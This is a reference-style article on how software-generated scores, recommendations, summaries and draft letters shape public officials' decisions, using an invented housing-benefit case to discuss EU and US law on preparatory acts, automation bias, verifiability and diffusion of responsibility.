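# How automated preparatory outputs influence the decisions of officials in public administration

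## What an automated preparatory output is and where the official comes in

An automated preparatory output is a score, recommendation, ranking, summary or draft that software produces before an official makes a decision that binds a citizen. Tax offices, benefit agencies, immigration services and courts use such outputs. The official keeps the legal power to decide. For example, a caseworker signs the refusal of a benefit, and a judge sets bail. In Hofmann and Pflücke's collection *Governance of Automated Decision-Making and EU Law* (2024), the public lawyer Herwig Hofmann writes that automated systems are generally one of several tools for a human decision-maker, who brings judgment to the final decision. *When is a decision automated?*, a legal study of European administrations, likewise describes systems that inform and support decision-makers rather than decide on their own.

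Automated preparation of officials' decisions is older than machine learning. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) take rule-based benefit administration as the classic case. They cite an influential 2002 account of a move from "street-level" bureaucracy, in which officials use their judgment case by case, to "system-level" bureaucracy, in which designers write that judgment into code. Preparatory outputs belong somewhere between the two, because software does part of the work but an official still signs the decision. The dispute is over how much the official contributes by signing.

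### One claim, from form to letter

An invented application for housing benefit shows where software can enter the process. Dora applies to her city after the bakery where she works cuts her hours. Her adult son moved out in March, but the population register still lists him at her address.

1. **Intake.** Dora fills in an online form. Software checks it for gaps and sends a receipt.
2. **Matching.** A program fetches her wages from the tax register and the names at her address from the population register. It finds the son and adds his income to the household's.
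3. **Score.** A statistical model, which analysts built from past claims, puts the chance that the city would overpay Dora at 20 percent.
4. **Selection.** The city cannot investigate everyone. A program ranks the week's claims by score and sends those at the top, Dora's among them, to an investigator. The others go straight to payment.
5. **Summary.** Dora uploads forty pages of bank statements and a letter from her son's new landlord. A language model condenses the file to half a page, which mentions a son at the same address and leaves out the letter.
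6. **Recommendation.** An eligibility program finds the household's income above the limit. The screen shows "refuse", with the box already ticked.
7. **Draft.** A language model writes the refusal letter, reasons included.
8. **Signature.** A caseworker, Halim, opens the file. He can read the forty pages, telephone Dora and untick the box, or he can sign.

Few offices would use software at all of these points, but using it at one is enough to raise the problem. When Halim looks, a single outdated register entry has already appeared in the calculation, the summary and the letter, so it seems to be three pieces of evidence.

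### The preparatory step and the final act

There is no legal decision until Halim signs the letter and the city sends it. A final administrative act is a public body's decision that has legal effect for the person concerned, and the steps before it are preparatory. Dora can appeal against the refusal, but she usually cannot go to court over the score, her place on the list or the summary.

A leading European authority for this rule is a competition case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981). In December 1980 the European Commission told IBM that it had opened a case against the company and enclosed a statement of objections, the list of charges to which a firm may reply. IBM asked the Court to annul both steps, but the Court dismissed the action as inadmissible. It held that a party can challenge a measure, whatever its form,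 if the measure's binding legal effects bring about a distinct change in that party's legal position. In a procedure with several stages, normally only the measure that definitively lays down the authority's position at the end meets this test. The Court made an exception for a step that itself concludes a separate procedure.

It reasoned that judges who stepped in early would have to rule on questions on which the Commission had not yet taken a position, and would mix the administrative stage with the judicial one. It added that IBM would still be protected, because it could raise any legal defect in the earlier steps when it challenged the final decision. American federal law follows the same pattern under the United States Code's *Actions reviewable* (2020), which lets a court reviewing a final agency action also review the preliminary or intermediate steps that nobody could challenge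 directly.

In the IBM judgment, the Court accepted that a statement of objections might show a firm that it ran a real risk of a fine, but called this "merely a consequence of fact" and not a legal consequence. Dora's score likewise has no legal effect, but if Halim signs because of it, the score in fact causes Dora to lose the benefit.

The rule treats her fairly on two conditions: that the official can still change course at the end, and that she learns enough about the earlier steps to attack them on appeal. Either can fail. Some steps may also escape the courts altogether. Oriol Mir, an administrative lawyer writing in Hofmann and Pflücke, gives the example of Spain, where an authority need not give reasons for a decision to carry out an inspection and nobody can challenge it. If the investigator clears Dora after four months, she has waited four months for her money and has no refusal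 to appeal against. (Under data protection law, courts have had to consider when a score already counts as the decision, which would shift the line.)

### Predictions and recommendations

The economist Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, bases a study of bail on the distinction between predictions and recommendations. A prediction is an estimate of a fact or a future event, such as a 20 percent chance that a defendant will miss a court date. A recommendation is a proposed action. Nobody can act on a prediction without a further rule, which Albright calls a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and different rules can lead to many different recommendations from the same prediction.

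To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an overpayment costs the city 1,500 euros and an investigation would prevent it. If the chance of overpayment is *p*, investigating saves *p* × 1,500 euros on average. A city that counts only the investigator's time, say 200 euros, should investigate whenever *p* is above 200/1,500, or about 13 percent. Dora, at 20 percent, gets "investigate". A city that also counts the effect of the delay on honest tenants, and puts the total at 600 euros, has a threshold of 40 percent, so Dora gets "pay". Both cities use the same model but assign different costs to investigating her, and Halim may never learn who set the figure.

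Albright arranges decision systems by how much they rely on algorithms, in four settings:

| Setting | What Halim would have in front of him | Who settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic information | The file | Halim |
| Prediction only | The file and "20 percent" | Halim |
| Prediction with recommendation | The file, "20 percent" and "investigate" | Halim |
| Binding rule | Nothing to decide | Whoever wrote the rule |

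People tend to call all of this "the algorithm", and studies that do so cannot separate the effect of new information from the effect of being told what to do. In Kentucky, judges already had risk predictions when the state added recommendations, and Albright found that the recommendations changed bail decisions independently of the predictions.

Mir uses a slightly different division, taken from American work on machine learning in government: systems that supply an input to the human, systems that propose a default the human can correct, and systems that decide without human intervention. The default deserves separate attention because an official has to make an effort to contest the result (to question it or depart from it), but not to agree with it. "Refuse" as a line of text and "refuse" as a ticked box propose the same action, but with the ticked box Halim has to do something in order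 to disagree.

### Selection, summaries and drafts

In Albright's settings, a file has already reached somebody's desk, but case selection happens earlier. Mir notes that public bodies often use algorithms to pick out possible infringements and fraud for investigation. Such a system can have an effect without ever recommending a refusal, because it determines whose papers anyone reads closely. Suppose Dora's bank statements contain irregularities, as most people's do, and her neighbour's contain the same ones, but his score is lower, so no investigator will open his. The ranking works much like a binding rule in his favour, while for Dora it starts an inquiry that a person will finish.

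This unevenness makes the whole system hard to classify. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examine profiling with several manual and automated stages. They note, among other complications, that a procedure can automate decisions for some groups of people and not for others. An agency may therefore truthfully report that officials take part in its decisions even if officials never see many of the claimants' files.

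An early output can also narrow what is left to decide later. In Hofmann's food safety example, software predicts a risk at a plant to inform the authority's choice about whether to act. The prediction may largely settle that choice, because the authority's legal duty to weigh all relevant facts may oblige it to react.

Language models also produce summaries and drafts. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that classifying a system by its role, as one that "suggests", may group a single risk score with paragraphs of text. Their typology instead sorts systems by technique into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. Hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote, while the others use models that learn from data. Readable rules can still cause harm. Their example is a rule that declines benefits after six months without work, which may exclude women on maternity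 leave.

Halim sees a score as one more item on the file, but he reads a summary in place of the file. If the summary omits the landlord's letter, nothing on the half page shows that it is missing, and he would have to open the forty pages to find out. Software that screens scientific papers for food-risk assessments poses a similar danger. Public consultation on the resulting opinion makes a missing paper easier to spot, as Mir observes, but Dora's summary gets no such consultation.

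A draft reverses the usual order of work. An official who writes the reasons for a decision has to work them out, and may discover while doing so that they do not hold. When Halim receives a finished letter, he sees the reasons before he has formed a view, and his task becomes looking for faults in them. This argument needs testing. Most field research on officials concerns scores and recommendations, so we cannot assume its findings apply to generated text.

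### Following too much, too little or unevenly

Psychologists began to write about automation bias in the 1990s, in research on pilots and computerised cockpits. The term covers two errors. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output despite available information that contradicts it. For example, a crew shuts down a healthy engine because a fire warning lights up, although the other instruments read normal. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. Halim commits an error of commission if he signs the refusal despite the landlord's letter on file. He commits an error of omission if, because the program raised no alert, he overlooks a medical certificate that entitles Dora to a supplement.

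The definition depends heavily on the word "available". Had the landlord's letter never arrived, the refusal would still be wrong, but Halim would not have shown automation bias. If his manager allows him four minutes a file, it is debatable whether page 37 was available to him in any useful sense, and what looks like faulty reasoning may be a staffing problem. Hofmann also leaves open whether such biases are a lasting feature of how people work with machines or will change as the technology spreads.

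Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, where people are reluctant to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better than they do. It often develops after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. Halim, who was misled by an outdated register entry last month, might start to ignore all register matches, including the correct ones.

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes. Suppose two claimants have the same score and the same flag. Halim accepts the warning about the claimant with a foreign surname but dismisses the other as a glitch. His record shows one acceptance and one override, which looks like balanced judgment. An average rate of agreement can therefore hide the pattern, which only a comparison by type of claimant would reveal.

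### What the evidence has to establish

Mir thinks lawyers overrate the official's signature because they are used to courts, where people settle disputes, and so trust a human at the end of the process to correct whatever is wrong with the software. He argues that officials very commonly accept automated proposals without examining them, and notes that in many of the documented American failures, humans made the final decision and missed the error. These cases show that an official's approval can be an empty formality, but not how often it is, because a study of malfunctions doesn't include cases in which a caseworker notices an error and corrects it.

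The effect of an output on the final act is the difference between that act and the one the same official would have taken without the output. In Halim's case, *D*₁ is his decision with the output, and *D*₀ is the decision he would have taken on the same claim without it. The output changed the outcome if *D*₁ and *D*₀ differ, but nobody ever observes both.

How often an official agrees with the output is a poor measure of how much the output influences their decisions. If software recommends refusing 30 claims and Halim refuses 28 of them, his override rate, the share of cases in which he departs from the output, is 2 in 30. The software changed three decisions if he would have refused 25 of those 28 anyway, and 18 if he would have refused only 10, but the records are the same in both cases. The changes will tend to occur in marginal cases, where a small influence is enough to alter the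 decision, and rarely in claims that any caseworker would grant or refuse on sight.

"Without the output" also needs a definition. As Albright notes, some studies compare unaided humans with an algorithm that decides alone, which is often the wrong comparison for policy because humans usually make the final decision. Others compare officials with and without an algorithm, without separating predictions from recommendations. The Kentucky study compares a prediction alone with a prediction plus a recommendation. For case selection, the alternative to Halim's refusal may be that nobody would have investigated Dora at all. For a summary, the fair comparison is with how a busy caseworker would actually have read the file, which may be poorly.

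That last point favours the software. Without any output, Halim tires, misses payslips and has his own prejudices, and Albright cites research in which algorithms alone outperform human decision-makers. Hofmann adds that automation lets an authority take more information into account, and that European law may require the authority to use good data where such data exist. So a finding that outputs change decisions does not show whether the decisions improve. If 12 of Halim's 18 changed decisions corrected a mistake and six introduced one, the city's decisions have become more accurate overall, but six people now have to win on appeal what he would otherwise have granted them.

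## Theory: why an official may find a machine result hard to contest

Halim has the power to untick the box, and Dora's file contains the letter that would justify it. Psychologists and lawyers have several explanations for why he might sign the refusal anyway. Some concern how little he can see or how little time he has, and others concern how much he trusts the machine. At least one would apply even if he thought the software was poor.

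### What the official cannot see

To check a result, Halim has to retrace the steps that led to it. He can do this with a hand-coded rule, at least in principle, by finding the income limit, the household's income and the son's wages in the total. A model that learned from data may give him no steps to retrace. The Italian constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini (2019) points out in *L'algoritmo incostituzionale* that many newer algorithms produce their own criteria of inference, often ones their programmers cannot understand. These algorithms are meant to estimate how probable an event is, and they do not explain why it will happen.

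A probability is also hard to refute from a single case. If Halim telephones Dora and concludes that she has reported everything correctly, he has not shown that "20 percent" was wrong, because a score of 20 percent means that four in five such claims would involve no overpayment. He would need the results of many similar claims to show that the score is too high.

Hidden inputs can mislead an official as much as hidden reasoning can. *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier 2023), a paper that combines psychology and public law, gives the example of COMPAS, American software that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. It used more than 130 input variables, but judges did not know that the severity of the crime was not among them. A judge who assumes that the score already covers severity will leave it out of her own assessment, so nobody considers it.

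To measure this difficulty, Hondrich and Ruschemeier use verification complexity, a concept from earlier research. It is the number of steps a person needs to check an output, where a step means acquiring, transforming, interpreting or using information. Halim would have to find the landlord's letter, compare its date with the register entry, decide whether the son still belongs to the household and recalculate the claim. None of this is difficult, but he needs a reason to start, and he finds none in the half-page summary.

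### Time and attention

If each check takes ten minutes and Halim has sixty files a day, checking alone would take ten hours. The conference paper *The Problem of the Automation Bias in the Public Sector* (2023) links a higher risk of automation bias to this kind of work, in which people routinely make many similar decisions. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) notes that the software that sorts the files may also determine the type or quality of human judgement each one receives.

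*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, gives the best-known psychological account of what happens under such pressure. They reviewed experiments on two problems that researchers had typically studied separately: complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated process, and automation bias in the use of decision aids. They proposed a single model that links the two through attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention.

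On this account, Halim neglects Dora's file that morning because it already has a result and a letter, so it can go out without his thinking about it. A ringing telephone and a claim with no recommendation get his attention because nothing will happen until he acts. He need not be lazy to work this way. His attention is limited, and spending it on the files that plainly need him is sensible as long as the software is right.

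Hondrich and Ruschemeier list three ways in which attention fails under a heavy load. People may cross-check incompletely, actively discount information that contradicts the machine, or look at that information without taking it in. Halim might never open the uploads, he might read the landlord's letter and decide that the register must be right, or he might look at the letter without absorbing it. The record would show the same signed refusal in all three cases. More time per file would help if he never opened the uploads, but it would do little if he had read the letter and dismissed it.

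The habit can also strengthen itself. Halim saves ten minutes each time he skips a check, and he rarely finds out that an output was wrong unless Dora appeals and somebody tells him months later. His own experience therefore suggests that skipping is safe. Expertise may not help much. According to the guide *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), automation bias and related problems affect experts as much as novices, often despite rigorous training, and seem to worsen as automation improves. FernUniversität in Hagen's research project page, *Automation Bias as a Legal Problem* (2024), likewise warns that expert knowledge does not protect people who make many similar decisions.

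It is uncertain how far all this applies to a benefits office. Zerilli and colleagues selected 35 systematic reviews on AI in government and were surprised by how little of that literature dealt with automation bias. Workload cannot be the whole explanation, because Hondrich and Ruschemeier cite studies in which people followed machines too readily even when they had only one task.

### Authority and anchors

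Those studies also suggest social causes, including the image of software as a powerful agent with superior analytic ability. Simoncini similarly argues that officials who rely on an algorithm can present public decisions as scientific or neutral, which gives those decisions an unfounded authority. "20 percent" looks like a measurement, although analysts had to choose which past claims to base it on and what to count as an overpayment. If a colleague called Dora "a bit risky", Halim would ask what the colleague had noticed, but he can't question the score in this way.

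Anchoring is a separate effect, and it can work on people who are sceptical. Those who see a number before making an estimate tend to adjust too little from it. Suppose Halim would have put the risk of overpayment at 5 percent if he had read the file without seeing the software's figure. Instead he sees "20 percent", thinks it far too high and settles on 12. He disagrees with the software, but his estimate is still more than double what it would have been. If the office investigates everyone above 10 percent, Dora will be investigated when she otherwise would not have been.

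Officials' opinions of a tool do not reliably predict what they do with it. Zerilli and colleagues report cases in which bureaucrats used an algorithm despite misgivings, and others in which they trusted an algorithm but did not use it. A staff survey that found widespread distrust would therefore not show that staff were overriding the tool's outputs.

### The burden of justification

If an office asks a caseworker for a written note whenever he departs from an automated recommendation, but for nothing when he agrees, he can agree with one click. Disagreeing takes a quarter of an hour and perhaps a conversation with his supervisor, even if he is right.

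This kind of inequality is central to Simoncini's theory. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing, but he thinks this safeguard fails against the "overwhelming practical force" of the algorithm. He claims that once an automatic system enters a human decision process, it tends over time to capture the decision. He attributes this to practical convenience, and expressly not to scientific value, accuracy or technical reliability. The system relieves the official of the "burden of motivation", meaning the work of examining the case and giving reasons for the result. Drawing on nudge theory, he adds that an automatic suggestion has the force of a default option, which an official can reject only with considerable effort and some risk.

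An official may find a machine result hard to contest without feeling any pressure from it. Simoncini and Longo (2021), in *Fundamental Rights and the Rule of Law in the Algorithmic Society*, argue that people experience an algorithm's interference as evidence-based support for their own decisions, not as an outside constraint. In their view, a person can lose freedom by asking a system to decide or by asking it only for the information on which to act, as Halim did.

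The citizen can hardly prove that any of this has happened. Simoncini calls it a *probatio diabolica*, a practically impossible proof, because the official can always reply that he considered the algorithm's assessment and independently agreed with it. Simoncini would therefore accept that a human has taken part only if the official can give his own reasons for agreeing, or at least information about the logic used. This condition is separate from statutory duties to give reasons. It would mean that agreeing with the algorithm also takes effort. But generated drafts weaken the rule, because Halim could repeat the draft's reasons when asked.

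Simoncini regards the legal presumption as the ancestor of automated prediction. Italian tax law has long presumed people's incomes from statistical indicators. Italy's Constitutional Court has consistently held that a judge who imposes a penalty can never be wholly bound by an automatic rule that prevents him from fitting the decision to the person. But a court can strike down such a rule because it is binding, which the "Refuse" on Halim's screen is not. Simoncini doubts that requiring human intervention can still prevent the machine's result from effectively determining the decision.

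Simoncini gives an argument but no measurements. His claim that the machine captures the decision over time can be tested, since it implies that override rates should fall over the years even if the tool gets no better. But a fall would not prove the claim, because officials who had learned that a tool was accurate would also override it less, and Simoncini sets accuracy aside as a cause without testing it. In some offices, agreeing with the machine may also burden the official more than overriding it. Dora can appeal against a refusal but has no reason to appeal against an award, so agreeing with "refuse" may bring Halim work later.

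### What a check is worth

An illustrative model, which is this reference's own and comes from no study, puts several of these obstacles on one scale. Checking an output pays for the official if

*e* × *d* × (*B* − *j*) > *v*

Here *e* is the output's error rate, *d* is the chance that a check finds an error, *B* is the value to the official of correcting it, *j* is the burden of justifying a departure from the output, and *v* is the burden of checking. The official bears *v* on every file he checks, but gains *B* − *j* only when the output is wrong and he notices.

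Let *e* be 0.05, *d* 0.6, *B* 100, *j* 20 and *v* 10, in arbitrary points. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.6 × (100 − 20) = 2.4, which is less than *v*, so Halim does not check. The table changes these values one at a time, except in the last row.

| Change from the starting values | Expected gain | Cost of checking | Does he check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 10 | No |
| Error rate rises to 0.25 | 12 | 10 | Yes |
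| A check always finds the error (*d* = 1) | 4 | 10 | No |
| No justification needed (*j* = 0) | 3 | 10 | No |
| Correcting an error is worth 400 to him | 11.4 | 10 | Yes |
| Checking costs 2 | 2.4 | 2 | Yes |
| *d* = 1, *j* = 0 and checking costs 4 | 5 | 4 | Yes |

With these figures, Halim would check if the file were quicker to read, but not if the written note were abolished. The note matters again once he knows about an error, for example because he came across the landlord's letter by chance. The error rate and the effort of checking then no longer matter, and he will override the result if *B* is greater than *j*. With *j* at 120, it is not, so he would sign a refusal that he knew to be wrong.

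*B* also measures only what a correction is worth to Halim. If a correction were worth 600 points to Dora and the city together, the gain from checking would be 0.05 × 0.6 × 580 = 17.4, well above the cost, so the city would want Halim to check even though Halim would still have no reason to.

In this model, better software can lead to more errors reaching claimants. With the other terms at their starting values, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 10/48, or about 21 percent. Suppose the city's first tool is wrong in 250 of 1,000 files. Halim checks them all, finds 60 percent of the errors and lets 100 through. The city then buys a better tool, which is wrong in 150 files. Checking is no longer worthwhile, so he stops, and all 150 errors reach claimants. Without his checks, fewer errors reach claimants than with the first tool only if the new tool is wrong in fewer than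 100 files per 1,000. In a 2024 article in *Government Information Quarterly*, Ruschemeier and Hondrich warn that excessive reliance can make the net effect of a decision support system negative, and this is one way that could happen.

The formula leaves out a lot. It gives every file the same error rate, but a caseworker who notices something odd will rightly suspect that file more. If the chance of error is 40 percent when a claimant has supplied two addresses, the gain from a check is 19.2 and Halim will make it, if the summary shows him both addresses. He also has to guess the error rate, and he has little evidence to go on if he never checks. The formula omits professional duty too, and many officials read the file because that is their job, however much effort it takes. (Blame and liability would change the values of *B* and *j*.) Finally, the formula ignores false alarms, in which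 a check persuades the official that a correct output is wrong.

### When following the machine is reasonable

A serious objection to everything above is that an official who defers to a more accurate tool may be acting sensibly, because checking also produces false alarms. Say the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 files, and Halim checks them all and corrects 30 of the 50 errors. If he also wrongly overturns 5 percent of the 950 correct results, he adds about 48 new errors. That leaves about 68 errors instead of 50, so claimants would have been better off had he left the files alone.

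Zerilli and colleagues accept the strong form of the reply. They note that when a system performs substantially better than people, human interference can degrade performance. Where the difference in competence is clear, they recommend a strict division of labour that effectively bars the human from interfering with the machine's outputs. They think handing tasks back and forth makes sense only when the human and the machine are about equally proficient.

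This advice suits the arithmetic of Dora's claim, which Halim should not redo by hand, but it suits the whole recommendation much less well. A tool may be better than Halim on average and still lack a fact that he has. Here the program added the incomes correctly but used a wrong register entry, which only Halim could question because he had the landlord's letter.

Zerilli and colleagues also define automation bias as overlooking or ignoring contrary evidence. On this definition, an official can reasonably trust a tool with a good record until such evidence turns up. Suppose that 30 of the 50 files with a wrong result contain something like the landlord's letter, as do 19 of the 950 files with a correct result. The result is then wrong in 30 of the 49 files with such a letter, or 61 percent, compared with 5 percent of all files. Halim could reasonably rely on the tool before he read the letter.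 If he reads it and still signs because "the system is right 95 percent of the time", he is applying a figure for all files to a kind of file in which the tool is usually wrong.

The harder case is the official who never checks the tool's results and so never sees contrary evidence. His reliance may be reasonable if someone else checks them, such as a team that re-examines a random sample of files each month and publishes the error rate. Without such checks, neither he nor the agency knows whether the tool deserves his trust, and a good record from five years ago is weak evidence of how well it works with the current register.

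Accuracy can be a good reason to accept a prediction, but Halim could not use a record of accurate predictions to decide whether the city should start investigating at 13 or at 40 percent. British administrative law forbids officials to fetter their discretion by following a policy without considering the individual case, so Zerilli and colleagues think uncritical reliance on a tool would probably be unlawful.

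### Verification as a condition of oversight

Ruschemeier and Hondrich find the law's distinction between automated and human decisions unconvincing, because the risks to the citizen are comparable whether a system makes the decision or only supports it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, while systems that support a human decision face far lighter rules. Ruschemeier and Hondrich argue that this difference makes sense only if the human brings the fairness and quality that the law expects of a human decision. But people are comparatively weak at passive monitoring and find it hard to judge how far to rely on a decision aid.

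They would keep the human involved, but count that involvement as meaningful only if the official can verify the output. They call this a minimum requirement, so more may be necessary. Verifiability in their sense depends on the system, the user (his confidence or tiredness, for example) and the context, such as time pressure. They argue that the weakest of these three limits how well the official can verify the output. If Halim had only four minutes, even a perfectly transparent program would be no use to him.

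The weakest-link claim is plausible, but the evidence Hondrich and Ruschemeier give for it is thin. They point to studies in which a change to the system, the user or the context affected automation bias. These studies show that each factor matters, but not that a strong factor cannot make up for a weak one, which would require experiments that vary several factors together. They do cite research in which explanations made automation bias worse by raising unwarranted trust, so improving the system alone can backfire.

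Halim can verify that the son has moved out, but he cannot verify "20 percent" from Dora's file, for the reason given earlier. A strict reading of the verification requirement would therefore rule out risk scores altogether. A looser reading seems more workable, and would let him check the facts that went into the score and ask for the model's record on similar claims. Stanizzi (2026), writing on comparative public law, also includes independent verifiability in a minimum constitutional standard for automated decision systems in administration, along with traceability, effective contestability and meaningful human control. An independent verifier could do the statistical work that a caseworker can't.

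As remedies, Hondrich and Ruschemeier suggest several levels of review, assessment of systems before use, rotation of staff, stronger rights for the people concerned, easier rules of evidence and substantive limits like those on fully automated decisions. They only list these, so how each would work is partly guesswork. Assessing a system before use could give officials an error rate to go by. Dora knows where her son lives, so a right to see and correct the household data would let her fix mistakes about it without using any of Halim's ten minutes. Rotation might interrupt the habit of approving one kind of file, but a newcomer would know less about what a normal file looks like. A second level of review could fail for the same reasons as the first if the reviewer sees only the summary and Halim's signature.

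The European Union's AI Act takes a narrower approach, requiring providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, object that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In Dora's case, the city, not the software vendor, decides how many files Halim gets a day and whether he must write a note to disagree.

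## Theory: how responsibility for a decision becomes diffused

Halim may also have a reason to sign because, if the refusal turns out to be wrong, he can truthfully say that the program recommended it, the register was out of date and his manager gave him four minutes. Each of these facts moves responsibility away from him. Diffusion of responsibility means that a person feels less responsible, or is held less responsible by others, when several people or systems contribute to a decision. But "responsibility" has at least four meanings here, and one kind can weaken while another does not.

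### Four meanings of responsibility

A person contributes causally to an outcome if the outcome would have been different had they acted differently. Legal responsibility is the duty to answer for a decision in law, for example by defending it in court or paying compensation. A person is blamed when others, such as claimants, journalists and superiors, hold the outcome against them. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that they must answer for the outcome.

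Suppose Dora loses her flat after the refusal and a newspaper reports it. The designer wrote the matching program to treat every register entry as current. The supplier sold it under a contract that does not cover errors in the city's data. A manager decided to send claims scoring above 13 percent to an investigator, and Halim signed the letter.

| | Causal contribution | Legal responsibility | Blame by others | Felt responsibility |
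|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Large: a prompt to confirm the address would have prevented the error | None towards Dora | None: nobody knows her name | None: she never hears of Dora |
| Supplier | Some: it could have tested the program on old entries | Little, because of the contract | Some, from the city | Little: its director sees bad data as the city's problem |
| Manager | Large: with a threshold of 40 percent, the city would have paid Dora without a check | Answers to the city, not to Dora | Little: the threshold is not in the letter | Some |
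| Halim | Small, if any colleague would also have signed | Signs for the city, which has to defend the refusal | Most: his name is on the letter | Anything from guilt to indifference |

These entries are invented, but such mismatches occur in practice. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes one in aviation. American federal rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this, although an autopilot now controls most of a typical flight. Blame need not match causes either. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that considerations of fairness and harm increased people's blame of designers and users but had little or no effect on how they judged the AI system itself. How responsible people feel has to be measured separately. *Don't blame me* (2026) is one experiment on how decision support affects this feeling among people who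 oversee automated systems.

The shares of responsibility need not add up to 100 percent. If Halim feels less responsible because a program checked the file before he did, the program's designer does not feel more responsible as a result. But after a scandal, the public may fully blame both Halim and his manager.

Halim's own sense of responsibility and the blame or legal trouble he expects can influence whether he signs. Each person's causal contribution matters more to someone who wants to prevent the next wrongful refusal, and who should probably start with the designer and the manager.

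### When a recommendation takes some of the blame

Albright formalizes the idea of blame-shifting in a model of bail decisions. A judge chooses between lenient bail, which releases the defendant without requiring money, and harsh bail, which requires money and may leave the defendant in jail. In the model, a decision can harm the judge only by damaging her reputation. If she is lenient and the defendant misses court or police arrest him again, her decision looks like a mistake. If she is harsh and the defendant pays, leaves jail and then misbehaves, people think she was right, so her reputation doesn't suffer. If he stays in jail, nobody can find out how he would have behaved.

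This lopsidedness also occurs outside courts. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that nobody learns whether an applicant refused by a bank would have repaid the loan. The lopsidedness is weaker in a benefits office, because Dora can appeal and show that the refusal was wrong.

The judge in the model compares two expected costs. She chooses lenient bail if

chance of misconduct × cost of misconduct < chance of detention × cost of detention

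where the left side assumes lenient bail and the right side assumes harsh bail. Albright then adds a recommendation to be lenient and contrasts two theories of what it does. On the beliefs theory, it can only change the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct. On the liability theory, it lowers the cost of misconduct, because a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever issued it.

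To tell the two theories apart, a researcher needs officials who already have the prediction when the recommendation arrives. Kentucky's judges were in roughly this position in 2011, when the state began recommending lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Under the beliefs theory, their decisions should not change, because the recommendation repeats what they already know. Albright's results fit the liability theory, under which lenient decisions should become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stay as common as before for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

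A simplified version shows the size of the effect. An official releases a person if

*p* × *c* < *d*

Here *p* is the chance of misconduct, *c* the personal harm to the official if a release visibly goes wrong, and *d* the perceived harm of detention (including the chance that harsh bail leads to it). With *c* = 10 and *d* = 2, the official releases anyone whose *p* is below 2/10, or 0.20. If the legislature recommends release and the official expects it to take 40 percent of the blame for a mistake, *c* falls to 6 and the threshold rises to 2/6, or 0.33. With or without the recommendation, the official releases a defendant with *p* = 0.15 and jails one with *p* = 0.40. But he releases a defendant with *p* = 0.25 only if the legislature recommends it, although the recommendation tells him nothing new about the defendant.

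Albright suggests that the effect also works in reverse, so that an official who releases someone against a recommendation to detain bears more blame than one who had no recommendation. If *c* rises to 15, the threshold falls to 0.13 and the defendant with *p* = 0.15 stays in jail. She acknowledges that her evidence for both directions is anecdotal. Judges in New York City told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. The Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal over low bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

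The prediction that separates the two theories is not decisive. If the legislature's recommendation convinced the official that needless detention is more harmful than he had thought, *d* might rise from 2 to 3.33 while *c* stayed at 10. The threshold would again be 0.33, even though no blame had shifted. Beliefs could also change without the test detecting it. Judges in the model know a defendant's risk level but not the probability behind it, so a recommendation to release "moderate" defendants might suggest to them that moderate means safer than they had assumed. Comparing officials who have more and less to fear from a scandal could help separate these explanations. If blame is the cause, a release recommendation should have a larger effect on a judge who faces an election next month than on one who is about to retire.

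The liability theory also leaves open whether the public shifts its blame. In experiments covering courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, *the algorithm let them do it the algorithm helped them do it* found that participants held a biased decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had given input. Input from a human adviser reduced responsibility about as much, so a memo from a colleague might protect Halim just as well. But *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested related worries in two survey experiments about judges and found no support for the hypothesised effects. The theory requires only that officials expect blame to shift, even if they are mistaken.

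It also matters who issues the recommendation. Kentucky recommended leniency for every score below 14 on a scale that ran to 24, and Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched how often judges were already lenient. The state therefore chose to recommend far more leniency than its judges were showing, and a judge could truthfully say so. Halim cannot give a similar answer if a manager unknown outside the office chose the threshold.

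### When departing from a recommendation costs more

In Albright's formal model, a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging for officials who follow it. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, instead model it as making mistakes more damaging for officials who depart from it. They describe this as a change in the official's preferences, because he weighs the same outcomes differently once he has seen the recommendation.

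Their official chooses between a safe action, such as detention, and a risky one, such as release. Let *w* be the cost of a wrongful detention and *r* the cost of a wrongful release. Without a recommendation, he releases if the chance of misconduct is at most

*w* / (*w* + *r*)

With *w* = 2 and *r* = 8, the threshold *w* / (*w* + *r*) is 0.20. If the program recommends detention, the official expects an extra penalty *k* for a wrongful release, and the threshold becomes *w* / (*w* + *r* + *k*). With *k* = 8, it falls to 2/18, or 0.11. A release recommendation may add a penalty *m* for a wrongful detention, and the threshold then becomes (*w* + *m*) / (*w* + *r* + *m*). With *m* = 2, it rises to 4/12, or 0.33.

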